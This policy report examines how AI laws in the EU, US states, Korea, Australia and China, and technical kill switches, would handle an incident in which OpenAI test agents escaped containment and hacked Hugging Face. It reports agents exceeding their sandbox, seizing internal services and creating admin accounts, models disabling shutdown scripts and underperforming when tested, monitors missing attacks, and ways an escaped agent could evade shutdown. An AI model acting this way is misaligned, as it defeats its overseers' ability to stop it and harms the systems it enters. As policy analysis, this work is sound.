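Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market or into service. According to Recital 25, this exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, and it also covers tests of future commercial products. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased prototype, so both exclusions might apply.

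The Commission has a better case over models that were already on sale. The exclusion ends when a model reaches the market, so it would not cover OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol if European customers already had that model at the time of the test. Article 55 also requires developers to deal with risks that arise from "the development", sale or use of a covered model. The Commission could cite the intrusion as evidence that OpenAI managed those risks badly. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter have a similar argument in mind, based on a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

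Another argument is that the law applies because the models reached the real internet, and an exception in Article 2 keeps "testing in real world conditions" inside the law. The escape does not fit the Act's definition of such testing well. The Act defines it as a trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data about how a system performs its intended task, and OpenAI had planned a contained test.

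The prototype is the hardest part of the case. Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes testing a model from "internal deployment", or making it available for the company's own work. On this reading, internal deployment can bring a model under the Act unless the model serves only scientific research, but earlier tests fall outside the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly supports this reading, because its exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk.

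The Act's reach also depends on location. It covers a company that puts a system into service for its own use "in the Union", while OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. The Act might cover an agent that writes code for staff in a European office, but probably not a prototype on trial in California.

If the Commission loses this argument, EU law will have a gap much like the one in the Lieu and Moran bill, which excludes structured testing. Lawmakers could close it without regulating every experiment, for instance by applying the incident-reporting and model-containment duties to any test of a system above the computing threshold.

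### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

EU lawmakers delayed other parts of the AI Act just as the Commission gained its powers over frontier models. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also reduced paperwork for smaller companies and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

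The delay affects Article 14, the part of the Act closest to an off switch. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The user's staff would do this, not a government official, and the duty depends on the system's purpose rather than its capability. A company that sells AI for running a power grid now has 16 more months before it must provide such a control.

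When it proposed the changes, the European Commission said that consultations throughout 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges". The main one was that the technical standards for compliance were late. Without them, companies have to guess whether their own methods will satisfy the regulator, and may have to redo the work if they guess wrong.

That is a fair reason for some delay, but it did not make compliance impossible. According to Commission slides in the files of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, the standards are voluntary and companies can meet their duties without them. The episode also weakens the argument that standing rules let companies plan. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, so companies that had prepared on time gained little from it.

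### Publishing, testing and auditing in the US states

US state laws rely more on public disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

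SB 53 addresses the use of AI inside a company more clearly than the AI Act does. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use of" their frontier models (quoted in Pistillo). This could matter for an agent that a company uses in its own research but never sells. But each developer writes its own framework for managing these risks, so it largely chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing.

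New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the state has opened registration for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, The Paypers reported in November 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws but is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

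Testers examine whether a model can, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, while auditors examine whether the company did what it had promised or was obliged to do, which may include running that test properly. A company could pass an honest audit even if its safety plan is weak, or test its models thoroughly and tell the public almost nothing. Few laws require publication, testing and auditing together.

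| Law | Publish | Test | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | A summary of the training content | Required, including deliberate attacks on the model | No regular audit; the AI Office may evaluate a model |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework | As the developer's framework provides | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework | As the developer's framework provides | Not required |
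| Illinois, SB 315 | A safety framework | As the developer's framework provides | Every year from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Labels on AI-generated content | Risk assessment, with results sent to the government | Not required |

Illinois comes closest to having all three, but its testing duty seems weaker than the EU's because a state auditor would mostly check whether a company followed its own plan. A stronger law would combine the EU's duty to evaluate models with the Illinois audits.

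The states' fines are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fines alone are unlikely to change its plans. The duty to publish may have more influence, since employees, journalists and customers can compare a company's conduct with its written promises, and a prosecutor can act if the company breaks one. The EU's fines are large enough to influence companies by themselves.

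### South Korea and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it combines rules for sensitive uses of AI with separate duties for the most capable systems. The government set the threshold for these systems at 10^26 computing operations, as in California. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea whom the ministry can contact and penalise.

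The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, and a developer that breaks the safety duties risks a fine mainly if it ignores such an order. A large American company could easily afford the fine, so the law probably depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the Korean government.

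Australia had considered standing duties before an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including tests before deployment and a way for people to intervene. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it decided instead to rely mainly on existing laws. The Medicare breach revived the debate, and by November 2026 the government was planning a crackdown on AI, Information Age reported.

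A duty to report would most directly address Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's late notice. The American state laws would not be enough, because their reports go to state officials, not to a foreign government whose systems an agent has entered. Australia would need a duty to notify the victim as well as the regulator. Developers would also have to monitor their agents, since the time limit for reporting usually starts only when a company learns of an incident.

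## China: state control at home and calls for controllable AI abroad

China regulated public chatbots three years before the EU could enforce its rules on frontier models. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of most public chatbots and register them with the internet regulator. The regulator is mainly concerned with banned content, especially political content. Chinese officials have also written a lot about dangerous abilities and loss of control, but mostly in non-binding guidance.

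### Development and security together

President Xi Jinping set out China's official position in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, four days before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" for growth and to encourage open-source AI. He wanted AI to advance with "both speed and stability".

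Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write that Beijing hopes AI will help with falling prices and an ageing population, but that a system beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control. The party tries to supervise what citizens read, so it has reason to worry about losing control of AI, whatever it thinks of the longer-term danger to humanity.

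Trump treats binding rules mainly as a handicap in a race, whereas Chinese officials describe safety as part of development. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, defended the officials' view in a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He argued that unsafe innovation does more damage and so may have little value. He wanted safety requirements to be proportionate to the risk.

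That works until a safety measure would seriously slow a valuable technology. Official texts give development and security equal weight, but the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, also calls promoting innovation the first priority. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

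### What Chinese law requires

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which cover services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, applies this test broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. In practice, companies wait for the CAC to accept their registration before launching a service.

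Regulators can also order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. But the measures exclude research and development that the company has not offered to the public, so they would not have covered a prototype like the one that entered Hugging Face.

In October 2025 China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add its first article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to address AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The new Article 20 directs the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not by itself require developers to test anything.

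Other parts of the amendment affect companies directly by raising the fines for breaking cybersecurity duties and extending the law's reach outside China, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes a shift towards regulating AI sector by sector, which suggests that industry regulators will impose further duties.

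China's revised national emergency plan, issued in February 2025, includes AI security incidents among the events that officials should prepare for. The Cybersecurity Law already let the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary regional limits on network communications during a major public security emergency. Cutting off a region's network is a crude way to stop one runaway agent, but these provisions make officials in Beijing less likely to have to rely on a law written for something else, as the US Commerce Department did in June.

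Companies may also have to pay for harm their AI systems cause. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion making providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Judges could therefore use official guidance to decide what a careful developer would have done.

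### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the guidance that deals most directly with shutdown. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre, both under the CAC, released version 2.0 in September 2025. Universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write it.

Version 2.0 recommends human control at critical stages of an AI system, so that people make the final decision. Sheehan and Singer quote it as suggesting "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker normally trips by itself, while one-click control needs a person to act. Neither phrase specifies who decides that a situation is extreme, or whether an official may overrule a developer that prefers to wait.

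Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change from version 1.0 a "major leap", China Daily reported. In his view, the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

Version 3.0, which TC260 published on 14 September 2026, is more specific about what might go wrong. It describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task after a user told them to stop. It also describes models that detected they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to raise their scores. The last of these closely matches the Hugging Face intrusion. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a system or trust safety tests.

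The same worries led Lieu and Moran to make interference with a shutdown a ground for a federal order. TC260 also discusses AI that improves itself, and warns that the technology's speed and direction may escape human prediction and control. In its preface, TC260 asks only for attention and vigilance, whereas California's advisers proposed a cap on recursive self-improvement two months later.

Both versions are guidance without legal force. When the state television interviewer asked how such a document could change what companies do, Wen replied that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. That is credible in China, where a company needs the regulator's goodwill to launch a product. Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Standards for labelling AI-generated content had already gone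 from plan to enforcement within months. China has so far issued no comparable binding rule on circuit breakers.

### What the tests look for

The national standard for generative AI services shows what a security assessment involves. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or split the country, as well as terrorism and obscenity. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields.

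The assessor keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and samples from it, and the model must answer at least 90% of the sampled questions acceptably. A second set contains questions the model should not answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third set contains harmless questions, including some about politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. Without that limit, developers could pass most easily by making a chatbot that refused to discuss China at all.

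None of the five groups covers a model's ability to plan a cyberattack, help someone make a biological weapon or evade a shutdown. Sheehan and Singer write that control over political content has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

A question bank is also the wrong way to test for dangerous abilities, because it shows only what a chatbot is willing to write. A model could answer every political question to the regulator's satisfaction and still be very good at hacking. To find out whether an agent can break into a network, testers have to give it a computer, a target and time, as Britain's AISI does.

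The system could still be useful for safety. China already has a regulator that reviews models before launch, a registration file for each service, and companies used to submitting test results. Adding a test of hacking ability would require a new standard and people able to run the test, while US policymakers are still debating whether to write such a review into law.

Finding those people may be the harder part. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September that China still lacked regular professional testing of guardrails (the technical limits inside a model), poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). His admission came on state television three days after the release of a framework that depends on such tests. Another expert in the same report said the intended system would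 combine companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

Evidence on the developers themselves is mixed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no public safety frameworks at three leading companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. A company may test privately, but outsiders cannot verify this. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did publish tests of dangerous abilities in 2025, covering areas such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. So the expertise exists in China, though a laboratory's voluntary research does not bind the companies.

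In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The gap is too large to dismiss, although the agency belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result, and the model is now old. The gap is also consistent with a system that rewards companies more for refusing political questions than for preventing criminal misuse.

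### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's first reason was controllability, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. China would ban the export of a technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. The ministry argued that terrorists or criminals who obtained it could attack critical infrastructure, and that restrictions would help keep AI under human control. Exports of AI tools that help find software flaws would need a licence.

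Safety explains only part of the list. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also wanted to keep core technologies in the country. The draft covers advanced chip design and methods for making solar panels, which have little to do with runaway AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the proposal to China's competition with Washington, although the ministry says the draft is not aimed at any country.

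According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article (荣, 2026), a large model's core technology would need an export licence if training used at least 10^26 computing operations, if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if its abilities ranked among the world's top ten. California and South Korea use the same computing threshold, but to trigger safety duties. The ranking threshold would cover a cheap but very capable model, which Newsom complained that SB 1047 would miss. However, a developer may not know whether a model meets that threshold until it is finished, and the answer can change when a rival releases something better.

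The consequences depend on how the model reaches foreign users.

| How a model above the thresholds goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| On a foreign customer's own servers | Export licence |
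| Through a new open-source release | Automatic licence available |
| Already public through open source or a published paper | Outside the controls |

In the first row, China would control the transfer of the technology but not its use, so a foreigner could keep using a powerful Chinese model as long as the company kept the weights. The US Commerce Department did the opposite in June, when it treated a foreigner's use of Fable as an export.

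The open-source rows are harder to reconcile with controllability. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but 荣 expects no real restriction on their open versions. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the size threshold but would not qualify for the exemption, because Baidu has kept it closed. ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu can still switch off, would therefore face stricter export rules than open models that nobody can recall. TC260 warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy.

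Beijing has economic and diplomatic reasons to accept this, since open models win foreign users for Chinese technology and support Xi's promise to share AI with developing countries. Another argument is safety, because outsiders can inspect an open model, whereas TC260 complains that closed developers design their safeguards alone and out of public view. The licence for new releases also lets officials intervene if they change their minds, though an automatic licence is unlikely to involve much safety review.

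The proposal is also somewhat inconsistent with China's complaints about other countries. In July Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and TC260 lists foreign export controls among the safety risks to the AI supply chain. The ministry defends the proposal by saying that its list is narrow and that most AI technology may still be exported freely. Until the controls are final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies.

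### Whether China lacks guardrails, and whether it would stop

A company launching a chatbot in China faces more checks beforehand than one launching in the United States, and a regulator can suspend the service. People in Western debates still sometimes claim that China has no AI guardrails, usually to argue that rules at home would only help an unregulated rival. The claim is false if taken literally, but it is much closer to the truth about the dangers at issue in this debate. China has no binding duty comparable to the EU's to test the most capable models for systemic risks, and its main AI rules do not cover models that companies use only internally. American developers face stricter duties of that kind under California law.

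Chinese officials' statements in the second half of 2026 offer little support for the other claim, that China would stop if others did. After Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace, the foreign ministry could have said that China would do so. Instead, its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

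Guo had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei had also wanted the United States to curb China's AI capabilities (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). To Beijing, a slowdown combined with such curbs looks like a plan to keep China in second place. Even an equal freeze would favour the United States, whose best models are some months ahead.

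The next day Guo was more conciliatory. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called for countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" against loss of control and said no country or company could solve the problem alone. This leaves room for a joint agreement, and China and the United States had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, according to People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026). But Guo did not offer to slow down, either alone or jointly with the United States.

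China might still hold back, depending on what other countries do. The party has its own reasons to fear a system it cannot control, and the United States has not publicly offered a mutual limit for China to accept or refuse. A binding Chinese cap on self-improving AI would be much better evidence that China is willing to stop than more speeches about human control. China has no such cap so far, only the warning in TC260's preface.

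## Whether a shutdown order could stop an AI system

British ministers say that no country alone can switch AI off, while the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act and California's advisers want officials to be able to shut down a dangerous system in an emergency. They disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A developer can stop a model on its own servers within hours, as Anthropic showed in June. An agent on other companies' machines is much harder to stop, because someone has to find it and then persuade or compel those companies to shut it down, and nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded.

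### Who can stop what

An AI agent needs access to a model, servers to run on, a network connection, working chips and electricity. Feldgoise and colleagues call dependencies like these "intervention levels", and they call whoever has technical control over a level its "intervention owner".

| Level | Who controls it | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|
| One user's access | The developer, or a company that resells the model | The user's legitimate work with the model |
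| The model service | The developer | The work of every customer who uses the model |
| The cloud account | The cloud provider | Anything else the customer runs on that account |
| The network | Internet providers, exchange points and the data centre's operator | From one address to every online service in the building |
| Chips | The data centre's operator | From one customer's job to everything in the data centre |
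| Electricity | The utility or grid operator | Everything in the building, once its backup power runs out |

These levels are not in strict order of severity. Disconnecting one chip affects almost nobody, while shutting down a popular model can interrupt work in many countries. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations that depend on a model to plan for losing it.

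Companies already sell narrow switches for stopping AI agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers one that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such a tool suits a company that wants to control its own agents, but it is less useful to an official trying to stop an agent that nobody has registered with the tool.

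The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer can block the account, or a network company can block the address. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge would require several broader measures at once, so several owners would have to cooperate.

### Models on their developers' own servers

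Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a cutoff switch at a single site is "probably technically trivial", since it can mean unplugging a cable. Anthropic's response to the Commerce Department supports this view. Noticing that something is wrong and deciding to act take longer than the cutoff itself.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI lists several chances it missed. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside the company's network, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July responders took an internal service offline after finding that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face between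 11 and 13 July.

The alert that finally led responders to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and they began doing so at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. A government with a shutdown power would probably not have acted sooner, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Automated monitors examine its models' actions and the reasoning the models write out as they work, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages responders at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The process should take about an hour at most if everyone follows it.

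OpenAI is building software that can find and halt every test of a given type, and that can end a test if nobody responds to an alert. Axios reports that the company's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". By 18 November, its monitoring covered all internal uses in which models have access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

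The 30-minute limit is a real improvement because it requires responders to pause when they are unsure. But the responders on 27 June seem to have had little doubt. They correctly traced the activity to a hacking test and let it continue. If staff treated a similar alert as a false alarm today, the limit would not help. Stopping the test in such a case would depend largely on two other changes that OpenAI promises: a list of behaviours that staff must escalate and a clearer rule on who may stop a test.

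OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company is judging the new monitoring against an incident it already understands.

Anthropic's results are less reassuring. Axios reports that the company ran its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors caught eight every time and missed 20 every time. Those figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced, and outside testers have since helped Anthropic fix some weaknesses. But AISI reported in December 2026 that recent models are becoming harder to oversee.

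An order to shut down a hosted model would almost certainly work if somebody knew there was a reason to give it. The order would be most useful when a developer knows about the danger but hesitates to act. Vermeer thinks commercial pressure could cause that hesitation even if the shutdown mechanism worked perfectly.

### Cutting the power

If the developer does not control the machines, or refuses to act, people often suggest unplugging the system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether American officials could lawfully do this and concludes that they could not do it quickly.

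The white paper treats cutting the power, the least precise and most costly measure, as the last of six steps. First, the developer or the company using the system detects the problem. Next, it disconnects the system from the network and cancels its credentials. The developer can then shut down the model, and the data centre's operator can then shut down the machines. If all this fails, the government can try to make network companies disconnect the site. A utility would cut the power only after that.

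Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want that last step in a moderately serious emergency. They suggest that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. They describe a mid-sized firm that has licensed a closed model from its developer, adapted it for commercial hacking work and installed it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware.

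Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It starts extracting money from them and adapts faster than their defenders. The firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer can't shut the agent down, and cancelling the known credentials won't be enough because nobody has a complete list of the accounts it can use.

This is a difficult case for the AI Kill Switch Act. A mid-sized firm would probably fall below the bill's revenue threshold, and the developer could not carry out a shutdown order. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for addressing who should decide to stop a system but neglecting how to stop it. That criticism is fair here, but less so for hosted models, which the bill requires large developers to be able to shut down. Alex Sobel's proposal in the British Parliament fits this case better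 because it would have let ministers send the order to a data centre.

The white paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is that the agent may be hard to find, and the utility cannot disconnect a building until investigators have identified it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent can run at many sites that are smaller and less visible than the one where its model was trained.

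Backup power could also keep an AI system running after its grid connection is cut. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. When a power line outside Washington failed, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup in about 30 seconds, according to ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. The US government relies on this ability. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reported that officials wanted East Coast data centres to leave more grid power for air conditioning. Many sites keep enough fuel for a day or more, which would give an agent time to spread if it can do so within hours.

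Disconnecting very large sites may also endanger the grid. In July 2024, 60 data centres in northern Virginia disconnected at once after a voltage fluctuation. The Belfer Center at Harvard says this left the grid with 1,500 megawatts of surplus power and forced emergency adjustments to stop the problem from spreading. Disconnecting one building would be much easier to manage, but an official who disconnected many sites to stop an AI agent could cause a grid emergency as well.

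The legal and institutional uncertainties may take longest to resolve. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting a building because of what its computers are doing. A Texas law, which people call a "kill switch" law, lets utilities disconnect data centres and other large, noncritical users during grid emergencies, according to pv magazine. The Spokesman-Review reported that the governor signed the law in June 2025 and that the state's utility commission would work out when and how utilities could disconnect these users. A utility could hardly use this law against an AI agent that hacks into hospitals, because the agent would not be causing a shortage of electricity.

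For these reasons, Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop" and conclude that, if private firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. A judge could order the data centre's operator to shut down the agent's machines. This is more practical than an order to the utility, because the operator controls the generators as well as the servers and can usually keep other tenants' machines running.

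A court order still takes time, and Heatmap notes that the agent might copy itself elsewhere before one arrives. The white paper accepts that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move before officials find it and issue an order. The paper's pessimism about the law may matter less in practice, since most data centre operators would presumably switch off a customer if they had good evidence that it was attacking hospitals. Officials would then spend most of their time finding the machines and gathering that evidence.

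### An agent on rented servers in two countries

Suppose a small security company runs an agent on servers rented from one cloud provider in Virginia and another in Frankfurt. Each site has a full copy of the model, under a licence that gives the developer no way to cut it off. The agent starts breaking into hospital computer systems in Ohio, and the company has lost control of its cloud accounts.

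The delays below are estimates, based where possible on what happened in July.

| Step | Official | Firm | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | None yet | A hospital | Hours to days |
| Trace it to both sites | The FBI and German police | The hospital and both cloud providers | Days |
| Decide to stop the agent | The Department of Homeland Security and its German counterpart | The security company, if anyone can reach it | Hours to days |
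| Stop the copy in Virginia | A federal judge, if the provider refuses | The American cloud provider | Minutes with consent, days without |
| Stop the copy in Frankfurt | A German court or authority, if the provider refuses | The German cloud provider | Minutes with consent, days or weeks without |
| Check that the agent has stopped | Investigators in both countries | Both providers and the hospitals | Days to weeks |

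Tracing could easily be the longest step. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models had attacked it. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, date the attack to 11 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents nine days later. That case was relatively easy because a large developer had records of its own tests and came forward. The security company in the example may have nothing useful to report. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House in September, would have the government's standards institute write standards for controlling agents. McEachran reports that one of the bill's backers, Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can see agents or "verify who built them".

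The hospitals can defend themselves without waiting for a shutdown. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, tightened access to its systems and arranged for serious alerts to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. These measures can protect one victim, but they don't stop the agent from attacking others.

Once investigators find the servers, the American government can ask the Virginia provider to suspend the account. If the provider refuses, officials need a court order, because an order under the Kill Switch Act as drafted would go to a developer rather than to the provider. The American order has no direct force in Frankfurt. The provider there may cooperate anyway, but if it wants a German order, American officials have to persuade German officials with evidence that may still be incomplete.

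They also have to decide whether to stop the Virginia copy first or wait until they can stop both together. If they stop it first, the Frankfurt copy can continue the attacks and perhaps start a replacement. If they wait, the hospitals suffer until the slower country is ready to act. With good evidence and two willing providers, both copies might be off within hours of being traced, though that would probably still be several days after the first alarm. If a provider is reluctant, a week or more seems likely.

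Even then, nobody can be sure that the agent has stopped. OpenAI records that its responders began shutting down the tests more than seven hours before they deleted an administrator account that the agents had created, even though the company owned the systems. In the example, investigators would have to search two providers' systems and every affected hospital for copies and stolen credentials. They could grow more confident over time, but they could not prove that no third copy existed.

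Shutdown is much easier when an agent runs on rented servers but sends each request to a model on the developer's own machines, as many agents do. The developer can then stop both copies by cancelling one account, wherever the servers are. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached other companies' systems, but OpenAI stopped them by ending the test runs on its own infrastructure.

An order could therefore stop an escaped agent that still depends on its developer's servers. If the agent has its own copy of the model, an order can probably limit the damage by shutting down the copies that investigators have found, but this may take days and leave other copies running. The British argument about jurisdiction applies mainly to the second kind of agent. Vermeer called shutting one down worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do", though he thinks local measures could be enough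 for the incidents seen so far.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Making AI chips that work only with valid authorisation would avoid much of the negotiation with providers and foreign courts. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed this in 2024 and called the authorisation an "operating license", according to Axios. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar plan, in which part of the chip could hold a digital certificate that a regulator must renew periodically. If a dangerous system were running on the chip, the regulator could revoke the certificate or decline to renew it.

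Mark Nitzberg suggested a faster version to Hall, in which every chip in a data centre must receive a message from the authorities each minute to keep working. Because a missing message stops the chip, nobody has to get through to the operator during an emergency.

Choosing how often licences must be renewed is difficult. A licence that lasts a month would do little to stop an agent that spreads in hours. If chips need a message every minute, a fault at the regulator could halt hospitals, banks and factories almost at once. HotHardware notes that the system would also be an obvious target for hackers. An authoritarian government could use it to shut down projects it disliked.

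A licence also does not show what a chip is running, so to stop the agent in the two-country example, the regulator would still need to know which chips to disable or accept a much wider shutdown. Once it had identified the chips, it could disable those in Frankfurt without asking the German provider. Germany might reasonably object to an American regulator having that power, and China would have even less reason to accept it.

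Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they need much stronger protection against tampering. It also wants countries with access to the most advanced chips to agree that all such chips will have the mechanism. Even with an agreement, chips without the mechanism would remain in use for years. Licensed chips might help in a future emergency, but governments cannot rely on them now.

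### Models that people have downloaded

A developer that has published a model's weights can withdraw them from its website, and a platform such as Hugging Face can stop hosting them. Both measures prevent some new downloads but do not affect existing copies.

The number of copies can be very large. ThreatDown, which sells protection against threats from such models, found more than 6,000 on Hugging Face that their publishers describe as "guardrail-free", meaning they have no built-in refusals. People had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. One user can download a model many times, so the number of people with copies is certainly lower. There are still far too many for any official to contact, and most of them have probably done nothing wrong.

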